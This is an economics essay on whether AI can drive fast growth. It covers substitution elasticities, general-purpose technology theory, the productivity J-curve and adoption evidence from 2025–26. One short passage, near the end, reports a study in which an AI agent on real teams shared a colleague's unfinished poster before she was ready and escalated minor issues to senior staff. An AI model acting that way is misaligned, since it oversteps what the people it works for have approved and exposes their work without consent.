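The case for large bottlenecks depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. That result assumes a σ of 0.2. At 0.5 output would double, and at 0.7 it would rise fivefold.

No one has measured the elasticity between all of an economy's tasks. Jones and Tonetti infer it from research on how easily firms substitute machines for workers. Estimates average 0.3 in one review of that research and range from 0.4 to 0.7 in more recent studies. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits because the estimates include the extra flexibility firms gain by moving tasks from people to machines. They also point out that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent around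 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as computing power soared. With an elasticity above one, that share should have risen. Together with the estimate from Demirer and colleagues, this evidence makes a value below one likely, but the value could still be as different as 0.2 or 0.6.

Past data may also be a poor guide to the future. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that some numbers the model treats as fixed could change as AI improves. Coey's main example is the production of ideas, because AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work. Coey also objects that the model assigns each task to either a person or a machine, whereas many people do tasks together with AI. If a reviewer with an AI assistant checks twice as much code, AI has eased the bottleneck without replacing the reviewer. This seems to be a real omission, and with it corrected, the model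 would predict faster growth even if the elasticity stayed at 0.3.

### Working around a bottleneck

Firms can also change the process. Email made stamping and sorting letters unnecessary rather than faster. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't allow for this, because its list of tasks never changes. In the model, people can find better ways to till the soil but can never stop tilling it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that set out to use AI to double its developers' output, measured in code changes accepted into the product. The company reached its target in ten months. Each reviewer soon had about twice as many changes to check. Automated review overtook human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. The company had apparently got past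 the bottleneck of human review by automating most of the checking.

The study covers a single company whose developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the faster pace may partly reflect who adopted it. Counting accepted changes also doesn't measure how useful the software is. The flat rate of later fixes is encouraging, but some faults, such as security holes, can stay hidden for years. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume that the bottleneck Chen and Stratton found is permanent. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the app marketplace researchers also expect better AI to ease the later steps.

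Coey makes this point more generally. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, but in practice inventors have the most to gain from working on whatever holds production back. This incentive has not always been enough. Employers and governments have wanted cheaper nursing and teaching for generations, but both still take a lot of human time. Code review was an easier target because it consists of reading text, which language models already do well.

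### How fast the last tasks could fall

Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still do some kinds of work for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks no longer involve human labour, so forecasters should ask when general-purpose robots will arrive.

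In the model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks determines how much an unfinished task holds back the rest, but not how long it stays unfinished. Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines take over about 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year comes from an era when engineers usually had to build a different machine for each job. A system whose learning carries over from one task to another could take over many tasks at almost the same time. If so, generality would affect the speed of automation as well as its extent, and historical rates would be too low to predict future automation.

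The date of 2030 is much harder to defend. Bayesian Investor cites AI's rapid improvement at cognitive tasks and some demonstrations of robot dexterity, and argues that what remains is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. But ordinary engineering can take a long time. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. Driving is also only one task, while the blog's forecast requires success at nearly all the physical work that growth depends on.

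Some limits would remain even with such robots. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of them, and Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources and the pace of organisational and political change. Robots could build more power stations and mines, but they could not make more land, and a planning dispute might take as long as it does today.

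## Technologies that many other activities build on

Jones's estimate of the gain from infinite software leaves out whatever people might invent once software cost nothing. Premise 3 is about those inventions. If wide use of a technology attracts further invention, the technology can keep adding to growth long after most people have adopted it.

A technology can be widely used and still speed up productivity growth only temporarily. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current. Nearly all work needs light, so cheap bulbs made workplaces throughout the economy safer and more productive. Once every workplace had them, there was little more to gain, and output per hour, though higher than before, went back to growing at its old rate.

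Electric power at first brought gains of the same sort, because wires wasted less energy than the belts that had carried power from a factory's steam engine to its machines. Then factory owners gave each machine its own motor. As Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey explain in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, the machines that used the most power no longer had to stand near the central drive shaft, so owners could line them up in the order of the work. That arrangement helped to make Ford's assembly line possible. Other inventors used electricity for refrigerators, radio and eventually computers. Each invention gave productivity a temporary lift like the light bulb's, and the lifts overlapped for decades. (Even the light bulb was not quite a dead end, since demand for lighting led to central power stations.)

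### Invention in two directions

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies*, turned this kind of history into a model. Their paper is the source of the three defining features: wide use, continuing improvement and invention by users. Bresnahan (2002), in *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge*, stresses invention by users in computing. He considers computing of little value until somebody invents useful applications for it.

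The model has one supplier of the core technology, such as a maker of motors, and several industries that use it. The supplier chooses the quality of the core, z. Each using industry chooses how far to develop its own products, T. The industry's earnings, Π, depend on both, and the main assumption is that

∂²Π ÷ ∂z∂T > 0

A better core technology raises the return on its users' own inventions. For example, an extra dollar spent on designing a sewing machine earns more if good small motors are available.

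When the supplier improves the motor, each industry that uses it finds it worthwhile to develop its own products further. Better products sell more, so the industries buy more motors. The supplier earns a margin on every motor, so it now gains more from improving the motor again, and the cycle repeats. It stops when neither the supplier nor any user would gain from more invention, given what the others have done. The same improvement earns the supplier more when more industries buy motors, which is how the model supports premise 3.

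The cycle usually stops too early, though, because inventors don't receive the full value of what they invent. Suppose ten industries use the same motor. New machinery would cost each of them $5 million to develop, and would be worth $8.5 million with today's motor or $10 million with a better one. The better motor would cost its maker $8 million to develop and add $15 million of value across the ten industries, so the economy gains if everyone goes ahead. But if the price of motors gives the maker a fixed share of what the machinery is worth, the maker needs a share of at least 53 percent to recover its $8 million from the added $15 million. Each industry needs to keep at least 50 percent to recover its own $5 million, so no price works for both sides. A detailed contract could solve the problem in this example, but in practice the two sides would have to write it before either knew what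 the other would invent.

Users also invent less than would be best for them as a group. An industry that develops new machinery buys more motors, which gives the motor maker more reason to improve them for everybody. But the industry pays the whole cost of its machinery and has no reason to count the benefit to the other industries. If new machinery is profitable only with a better motor, and the maker will develop one only if six customers commit to buying it, every industry may wait for the others and nothing gets developed. A large early buyer can break the deadlock, as the US military and space programme did when they bought most of the first microchips.

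So the model supports a weaker version of premise 3, in which wide use attracts invention, but less than would be worthwhile. The model also assumes that improving the core technology makes users' inventions more valuable, which needs evidence for any particular technology.

### General tools and dedicated ones

A general technology has these effects only if users prefer it to a tool made for their own purpose. Bresnahan and Gambardella (1998), in *The division of inventive labor and the extent of the market*, argue that users' choice depends on how the market is divided. They tend to favour a general tool when its development cost can be spread over many distinct uses, and dedicated tools when there are a few very large uses, each big enough to cover the cost of developing its own.

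Suppose a general tool costs $100 million to develop and wastes 5 percent of the value of each use because it fits imperfectly. A dedicated tool fits perfectly, but each use needs its own, at $10 million apiece. The table shows the total of development costs and waste for three markets.

| Market | Cost with one general tool | Cost with dedicated tools |
|---|---|---|
| 4 uses worth $500 million each | $200 million | $40 million |
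| 40 uses worth $50 million each | $200 million | $400 million |
| 40 uses worth $250 million each | $600 million | $400 million |

Four uses worth $500 million each and forty worth $50 million each both total $2 billion, but dedicated tools are cheaper for the four and a general tool is cheaper for the forty. Market growth therefore favors the general tool when it comes from new kinds of use, while growth in existing uses eventually makes a dedicated tool worthwhile. With these numbers, any use worth more than $200 million would do better with its own tool, even after someone has paid for the general one. If the largest customers leave, the remaining ones have to cover the $100 million.

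Users can adapt a language model with written instructions, which may reduce the waste from poor fit. If the waste fell from 5 percent to 1 percent, a use would have to be worth more than $1 billion to justify a dedicated tool, so the general tool would be cheaper for all forty of the $250 million uses.

### Is it a useful category?

Some economic historians doubt that general-purpose technologies form a real class. Baily and colleagues' 2025 paper lists sixteen, adapted from a book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar. They range from the domestication of plants to lean production, a way of running factories with little waste. Other scholars accept only two or three since the Industrial Revolution. Bekar and colleagues treat the economic historian Alexander Field as the representative critic. He points out that the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably a large effect on productivity, while the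 felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly any effect. He also asks whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to share a label.

Bekar and colleagues reply with a stricter list of six characteristics. A general-purpose technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies. It makes many later inventions possible, and some of those transform society or politics. It has no close substitutes, has a wide range of uses, and starts out crude. The felt-tipped pen doesn't qualify because other pens do much the same job. The theory is also consistent with a single-purpose invention, such as the cotton gin, having large effects. They accept that the boundary is a matter of degree, as it is for "monopoly" and "oligopoly", terms economists find useful even though no exact number of competitors separates them.

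This is a reasonable defence of the category, but it changes which conclusions the category can support. Bekar and colleagues deliberately include technologies with a single generic use, such as the printing press, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship, provided that most of the economy uses them. A sailing ship is very widely used, but it only carries things across water, so it has little of the breadth of a language model. If wide use attracts invention, a narrow system that everyone depends on could attract as much invention as a general one.

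General-purpose technologies are easier to identify in hindsight than to forecast. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that people can argue about when it became one. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the same promise but never became efficient enough to spread. Nobody could have planned some of the most important consequences, either. On Columbus's Atlantic crossing, the angle between his compasses and true north kept changing. The resulting navigational problem stimulated research on magnetism, which was an early step towards electric power. Bresnahan similarly distinguishes the benefits of reuse that economists can see afterwards from what an inventor knew at the time.

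Attempts to test the idea with data have also run into problems. Moser and Nicholas examined patent citations in 2004 and concluded that electricity was not a general-purpose technology, because later patents in other fields cited electrical patents less broadly than chemical ones. Bekar and colleagues reply that the patent for a household appliance doesn't need to cite electricity, even though the appliance is useless without it. They are surely right about that, but they also argue that evidence can prove that a technology belongs in the class and can seldom prove that it doesn't, since researchers may not have looked in the right places. That makes the label so hard to refute that it is not much help in deciding whether a new technology deserves it.

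A general-purpose technology does not always speed up growth. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares the spread of electric power in the factories of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. It finds that productivity gains varied widely, with no general boost of the kind many models predict. Bekar and colleagues reply that only the early models made a slowdown or surge inevitable. They also cite the laser as a general-purpose technology that never disrupted the economy. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, but few users had to reorganise because lasers fitted into existing ways of working. Knowing that AI had every feature of a general-purpose technology would therefore not be enough to predict how much it would add to output.

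Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, think AI is influential but that economists have put it in the wrong class. They see it as a large technical system, like the Internet, made up of algorithms, computing power, data and the rules of the particular problem. In the model of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, one supplier improves one core technology for many users. In AI, by contrast, carmakers want chips that drain less battery power, drug companies want algorithms they can explain and medical data they can lawfully use, and progress in one part often waits for progress in another. Vannuccini and Prytkova also argue that AI is replaceable, because most firms could return to older software or to people if they had to give it up.

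A large technical system can also be a general-purpose technology. Electricity depends on components such as generators, transformers and transmission lines, and historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of a large technical system largely from the history of electric power. Electricity can also fit Bekar and colleagues' definition of a general-purpose technology as an evolving body of knowledge spread over many devices. Describing AI as a system is still useful because it draws attention to shortages of chips, data and power as well as to what users invent. The point about substitutes is also partly right, since a hospital can write its letters without a language model but can't run a scanner without electricity. That point will apply to fewer activities if firms start selling products that only AI makes possible.

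### Does AI qualify?

Of the three features, continuing improvement has the best support. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, look for cases in which developers get more from the same spending, because better test scores alone can come from a bigger model and more computing power. They report that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. In 2007 a $349 graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, could perform 0.3 trillion operations a second. In 2024 a $299 one could perform 15.1 trillion, so the price of a given amount of computation had fallen by about 98 percent. Practical performance has improved too, as the rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores shows.

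The evidence of wide use has changed a great deal since Vannuccini and Prytkova wrote that AI had many uses but that few businesses used it much. Their description was fair at the time, since only 2.8 percent of firms in a US Census Bureau survey covering 2017 used or were testing machine learning, the method by which software learns from data. By March 2026, about 17 percent of US firms used AI, according to a newer article by Baily and colleagues. The two surveys ask different questions, so the increase is only approximate. The consultancy McKinsey reported 88 percent in November 2025, but its respondents come disproportionately from large corporations.

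These figures are weak evidence of how much people use AI once they have it. In late 2025, half of US workers told the polling firm Gallup that they had used AI at work, but only 13 percent used it daily. Anthropic's usage data from early 2025 showed a similar concentration. Occupations that made up 87.6 percent of US employment accounted for a share of requests to Claude that was at most slightly larger than their share of jobs, while programmers, scientists and some others accounted for a far larger share of requests than of jobs. By May 2026, 31 percent of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with an average of 7 percent across all sectors. AI now has many uses and users, but in most occupations it is still far less essential than electricity.

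Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2023), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, used job advertisements to compare machine learning with other emerging technologies. They wanted a method that didn't depend on hindsight, and advertisements record demand for a new skill long before productivity statistics change. They concluded that machine learning and related data science, taken as a cluster, were relatively likely to become a general-purpose technology. This result dates from before most employers had heard of chatbots. The later growth in AI use is consistent with it, but advertisements for specialists show what employers hoped to do, and some of those projects will have failed.

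For the third feature, invention by users, researchers mostly turn to patents. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in a paper for the OECD called *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, conclude that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, appears to have all three features. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* reports their patent counts for 2000 to 2023, which cover more than twenty areas of application:

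| Area | Generative AI patents |
|---|---|
| Software | 32,780 |
| Life and medical sciences | 5,994 |
| Business solutions | 5,473 |
| Banking and finance | 1,420 |

Inventors in many fields evidently see a use for generative AI, but software has more than five times as many patents as medicine, the largest of the other three areas. The counts also don't show whether anyone uses the inventions, or whether the patents came from hospitals and banks rather than from technology companies that hope to sell to them. The source of the patents matters because Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model requires the industries that use a technology to invest in inventions of their own.

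More recent patent figures give some sign of such investment. The number of new generative AI inventions in published patents rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to 37,808 in 2025, according to *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, holds 1,144 such inventions, 853 of which appeared in the last two years. WIPO links them to uses such as managing the grid and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. The German engineering company Bosch has also joined the 25 largest holders. Both are industrial firms applying AI to their own work, much as factory owners once applied the electric motor.

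However, the total is less impressive than it looks. SoftBank, the Japanese telecommunications and investment group, holds nearly 3,000 of these inventions and filed almost all of them in a single year. Patenting an invention in more than one country is a rough sign that its owner expects it to be valuable, and only about 9 percent of the inventions published in 2025 had such patents. The number of these international inventions rose by 71 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the total rose by about 170 percent. The 71 percent figure probably understates the growth in valuable inventions, because owners may still file recent patents in other countries and Chinese firms mostly file at home.

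Even the definition of an AI patent is unsettled. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of identifying AI inventions among US patents from 1990 to 2019. Only about 1.4 percent of the patents counted as AI under all four methods, and AI appeared more general-purpose under some methods than others. Together with the misleading result for electricity, this is a reason to treat patent counts as rough clues about users' inventions.

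The products that Baily and colleagues present as knock-on inventions don't settle the question either. They include ChatGPT itself, programming assistants, AI agents and a kit from the chipmaker Nvidia for adding AI to robots. Most come from companies that already sell AI or the chips it runs on. They make the core technology easier to use, which is valuable, but they are more like a better motor than the assembly line. Reorganised hospitals or new kinds of insurance would be stronger evidence. In finance, healthcare, electricity and information, Baily and colleagues found companies experimenting with ways to cut costs, and some of these efforts had been disappointing so far.

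Bresnahan, who helped create the theory, has been more sceptical about AI than many economists who use the theory. According to Vannuccini and Prytkova, he argued in 2019 that AI had achieved global reach mainly through one activity, online retail and marketing, where a few very large companies accounted for most of its use. He also observed that AI typically replaced one whole production system with another, as when online shops displaced physical ones, and that it did so mainly where production already relied heavily on capital. Baily and colleagues report that in 2024 he found adoption concentrated where users had less need to invent anything, such as in companies that had been highly digital from the start.

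Factory owners did the reverse with electricity, so invention by users is the least well-supported of the three features, and premise 3 depends on it. But the evidence is recent, and electric motors also took more than a few years to transform factories. If the same companies were still the main users a decade from now, Bresnahan's observation would count much more heavily against AI.

Baily and colleagues conclude that there is suggestive evidence for all three features, and that generative AI may also be an invention that makes research more efficient. They expect a noteworthy rise in productivity but consider a wide range of outcomes plausible. They are cautious partly because past growth already includes the contributions of computers, the Internet and earlier forms of machine learning. If the gains from those technologies are now running out, generative AI will have to replace those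 gains before growth can rise above its usual rate.

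## Why broad effects arrive late

Inventing new uses for a general technology and reorganising work around them take time and money. Economists use the term complementary investment for spending on the new skills, processes, equipment and organisation that a user must add before benefiting from the technology. A bank that buys a program to flag suspicious card payments needs little of this investment, because its investigators already check such payments and now get a better list. If the bank wants AI to change how it approves, prices and manages loans, it has to reorganise several departments. If the largest gains require this kind of reorganisation, a technology could satisfy premises 2 and 3 and still add little to output for many years.

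### Replacing a step or redesigning the system

*Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, contrasts two ways of using AI. Financial firms used AI to improve fraud detection but left the work around it much the same. Google, Facebook and Amazon, which were already highly digital, built products and workflows around AI's predictions.

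A hospital example shows why redesign is hard even when the technology works. Using records of 246,265 emergency visits, two researchers built an AI system that predicted heart attacks better than the hospital's doctors did. A doctor who suspects a heart attack can order a stress test for about $4,000, or go straight to catheterisation, in which a cardiologist inserts an instrument into the coronary arteries, for about $28,000. Agrawal and colleagues assigned rough values to each outcome for doctors and for hospital administrators. Under these values, both groups prefer to start with the stress test if a patient has a 15 percent chance of a heart attack, and both prefer to skip it at 99 percent. At 50 percent, doctors still want the stress test first, but administrators want to go straight to catheterisation.

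A better prediction can therefore cause a dispute that did not arise when predictions were vaguer. The administrators could stop offering stress tests, but the doctors might resist, and settling the dispute could require new billing rules or legal protection for doctors. An administrator who foresees this may decide not to adopt the system.

The heart attack program shows that narrow tools can also need a lot of complementary investment. The amount depends more on how many other people's decisions have to change than on how many tasks the system can do. A general technology usually needs more in total because it affects more decisions, and each field has to work out its own changes. But it also has easy uses that spread quickly. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000. Email and web browsing were slightly more common outside the big cities, where they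 saved more on communication. Advanced systems for managing a whole business were more common in big cities, where firms could find experts to install them. Without such expertise, the investment may not pay off at all. Some hospitals adopted electronic medical records with few specialists nearby to help, and six years later their costs were substantially higher, with little benefit.

### Forty years of electric motors

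In 1987 economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity. The first power stations had opened about two decades earlier, but in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share of factory power passed 50 percent by 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, with growth speeding up in 13 of the 14 main industry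 groups.

Factory owners had good reasons to electrify slowly. Many first adopted "group drive", in which one motor turned a shaft that ran a cluster of machines. They often left the old engines and belts in place, so they had more equipment without much more output. The larger gains from giving each machine its own motor came mainly in new buildings. A new factory could have a single storey and lighter walls because it didn't have to support heavy overhead shafts, and workers could change one section without stopping the rest. Few owners would scrap a serviceable factory for these benefits, so the new designs appeared first in growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment, and elsewhere as old buildings wore out. Electricity was also relatively expensive until regional power companies cut their real prices after about 1914.

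David found that the growth in electric motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration in the 1920s. David and Wright also emphasise the end of mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade before, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. Forecasters therefore can't assume that AI will have the same forty-year delay. David warned against taking the comparison with computers too literally, and one of his reasons suggests an even longer delay. Companies can keep using old records and procedures indefinitely because, unlike factories, these don't wear out.

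### The productivity J-curve

Accountants record a company's new computer as an asset, but the months its employees spend learning to work differently appear in the accounts only as wages and perhaps lower sales. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how this unrecorded investment distorts measured productivity.

Suppose a company has 100 workers and sells $10 million of services a year. In the first year of an AI project, ten workers stop serving customers and write new procedures. Those procedures then add $250,000 a year to sales for five years, after which they are obsolete. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the extra sales are worth almost exactly the $1 million that the company gave up.

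| | Before | Year 1 | Years 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10 million | $9 million | $10.25 million |
| Value of new procedures, unrecorded | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| Recorded sales per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $102,500 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10 percent and then jumps by almost 14 percent, roughly tracing the letter J on a graph. Both movements are misleading. In year 1 the workers produced as much as before, but a tenth of their output was procedures, which weren't counted. In later years they seem 2.5 percent more productive than at the start, but the extra sales are only the return on those procedures. The company is better off only if the procedures turn out to be worth more than they cost.

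The same error can affect a whole economy for years, because firms start at different times and keep investing. In the model, official figures understate productivity growth by

unrecorded investment per recorded dollar × recorded investment's share of output × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

In a simple example, firms spend 1 percent of output on AI equipment and make $2 of unrecorded investment for each dollar of it. If this investment grows by 30 percent a year while the capital stock grows by 10 percent, the figures understate productivity growth by 2 × 1% × (30% − 10%), or 0.4 percentage points a year. If the investment then stops growing while capital still grows by 10 percent, the figures overstate productivity growth by 0.2 points.

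In the version published in 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that correcting for errors from computers and software puts the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9 percent above the official figure. For AI, they found effects that were small but growing. They use share prices to estimate unrecorded investment. If a dollar of software goes along with several dollars of stock market value, they attribute the excess to unrecorded assets and adjustment costs. But investors also pay more for companies with little competition, and are sometimes too optimistic, so the estimates could easily include assets that don't exist, especially during an investment boom.

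The J-curve also explains disappointing figures too easily. We would expect low productivity early in a costly reorganisation, but also from a technology that doesn't do much. To distinguish between the two, researchers need to follow the same firms for several years.

### What happened in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for US manufacturers in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using Census Bureau data. Most of the AI they studied was older than chatbots and included cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will break down. About 23 percent of plants used some AI in 2021.

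In a panel of about 55,000 firms, scoring one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use was associated with a performance loss of about 2 percent between 2012 and 2017. A difference of one standard deviation is fairly large but not unusual. Over the next four years, the early adopters grew faster than other firms in sales, employment and output per worker. In a separate comparison of plants in 2021, total factor productivity was 1.33 percent lower where AI use was one standard deviation higher.

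McElheran and colleagues also report a far larger estimate, a productivity loss of about 44 percent. Well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the harm it does at first. To correct for this, the researchers used the fact that plants adopted more AI when their managers did not report a lack of AI expertise. The resulting estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt depended on expertise, about 3 percent of the sample, and these plants tended to have less digital information than average. McElheran and colleagues do not consider the figure typical, and the smaller estimates seem a safer guide to what most adopters experienced.

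Production in these factories actually got worse for a while, unlike in the accounting example of the J-curve, where the company was as productive as ever. Unfinished goods piled up, and older plants abandoned management practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor employees. Losing these practices may explain about half of the fall in productivity at older plants. Younger firms, with fewer established routines to disrupt, did better.

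This is good evidence that early losses and later growth can happen at the same firms. It doesn't show that the growth made up for the losses, because the data end too soon. The growth figures also include only firms that survived until 2021, so they leave out any that failed partly because of AI projects.

### Where things stood in 2026

Use of newer kinds of AI has spread well ahead of any measurable gain. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the following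 three years, or by 2.25 percent at American firms.

An average gain of 1.4 percent over three years is nearly half a percentage point a year. That is much closer to Aghion and Bunel's forecast than to Acemoglu's, although sales per employee is not the same measure as total factor productivity. Executives may also have missed small past gains, since a 1 percent change in sales per employee is hard to notice when demand and prices are changing too, but they would probably have noticed gains large enough to transform their firms.

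National statistics are more open to dispute. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who developed the J-curve, estimates that US productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He thinks the country is moving from investment to a "harvest phase", but he wants to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. By that measure, labour productivity in late 2025 was only 0.2 percent higher than a year earlier.

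In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had only small effects on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Adoption is growing fast, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The economists still expect large, lasting effects eventually. Their sceptical reading of 2025 seems the better one, because it is hard to see how AI could have caused a national pickup that nine in ten executives did not notice at their own firms.

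There is some sign that AI now brings large gains to a few small teams. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who studies AI at work, writes that executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively keep telling him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier. They say the result has been infighting between departments rather than a boom across the company. Mollick blames this partly on the products, which let one person direct many AI agents but do little to help people work together.

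These are executives' impressions, and nobody has measured the teams' output. If they are roughly right, the gains still might not show up in the statistics, because the teams are a small part of the company. Four teams of three make up 0.12 percent of a company with 10,000 employees. If they do ten times as much work, the company's total rises by about 1 percent. If they do a hundred times as much, it rises by about 12 percent, but only if legal, sales and other departments can use the extra work. Who adopts AI may also matter. Economist Alex Imas suggests in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that skilled and experienced workers may be more likely to adopt it, whereas experiments tend to find that less skilled workers gain more from it.

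### How fast can users adapt?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to change the economy, as electricity did, because people and institutions adapt slowly however fast the technology improves. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but still consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. At 4.5 percent a year an economy nearly doubles in 15 years, while at 10 percent it more than quadruples.

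Frey expects delay because of what he calls the verification tax. Unlike a spreadsheet, which calculates reliably, AI can make plausible mistakes, so an expert has to check its work wherever errors have serious consequences. In customer support, where answers are easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent. In a trial with experienced programmers working on their own projects, AI made them about 19 percent slower, partly because they spent time reviewing and correcting its output. Frey argues that wider gains will have to wait for audit trails, professional standards, insurance and court rules, which all change more slowly than AI models.

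The trial of programmers is weak evidence about the present because it used tools from early 2025. The software company that automated most of its code review shows that checking can also take less human work. Frey's point about responsibility will probably hold for longer. A judge or an insurer may want a named person to answer for a decision even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than that person would.

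People who expect faster change point out that software doesn't need a new building. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 5 percent in February 2024 to 18 percent in December 2025, according to Yotzov and colleagues. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from 5 to 50 percent of factory power. The comparison overstates AI's spread, because a firm counts as a user even if it barely uses AI, whereas a motor counted in proportion to the power it supplied. It still shows that access is spreading much faster than it did with electricity, but there is much less evidence on redesign.

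A more radical argument is that AI can do the adapting. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version of it in which automated AI engineers solve "all the remaining bottlenecks" themselves. Unlike an electric motor, which could not help redesign a factory, AI can already write software, convert old records and draft training materials. If complementary investment consists mostly of work like this, AI will make it cheaper, and the history of electricity will be a poor guide to how long it takes.

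In the hospital, however, doctors and administrators wanted different things, and a more capable AI system would not by itself settle whose preference to follow. Present systems also misjudge how to behave in organisations. Mollick describes a study in which Google researchers placed an AI agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. It did a lot of useful work, but it also shared a link to an unfinished poster before its owner was ready to show it and took minor problems to senior staff. Better models may avoid such mistakes, but colleagues would still have to agree on what the agent may decide.

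New firms could avoid much of this delay. A company that starts with AI has no old procedures to abandon or departments to reconcile, much as a new factory in the 1920s had no drive shafts to remove. McElheran and colleagues' finding that younger manufacturers lost less fits this. Surveys of established firms would miss such a change at first. Yotzov and colleagues note that their sample leaves out firms that have yet to open, and Americans are starting businesses much faster than before the pandemic. Starting afresh is easier in software, where a three-person firm can win customers from a large rival within months, than in health care, where a new hospital needs a building, a licence and doctors.

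## Whether many narrow systems can replace one general system

Under Premise 2, covering many interdependent tasks is valuable, but one system doesn't have to cover them all. A hospital could use a single AI to read scans, schedule operations and write letters, or it could use a separate program for each job. The choice matters for safety as well as cost, because some researchers hope that society could get most of AI's benefits from tools without building the most powerful general systems.

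### How specialists beat a better generalist

The coder and writer from the harmonic-mean example belong to a small imaginary economy. Imas and colleagues fill it with six coders and six writers, each with 9 in their own skill and 1 in the other, and work out what firms they would form. The answer depends on two kinds of ability. Competence is how well a firm's members do its tasks, measured by the harmonic mean of their average skills. Coordination is how well the members work together, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows:

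output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

Here m is the number of workers and c is their average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The last term is the loss from meetings and handoffs, which grows with the firm as long as c is below one. The coders and writers all have a c of 0.75, and at that level a firm of six produces the most per worker.

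A firm of six coders has a competence of 1.8, while one of three coders and three writers has 5. The other two terms are the same for both firms:

- six coders: 1.8 × 4.48 × 0.615 = 5.0
- three coders and three writers: 5 × 4.48 × 0.615 = 13.8

Each unit of output sells for 0.3, so a coder's wage rises from 1.49 to 4.13, although nobody has become better at coding.

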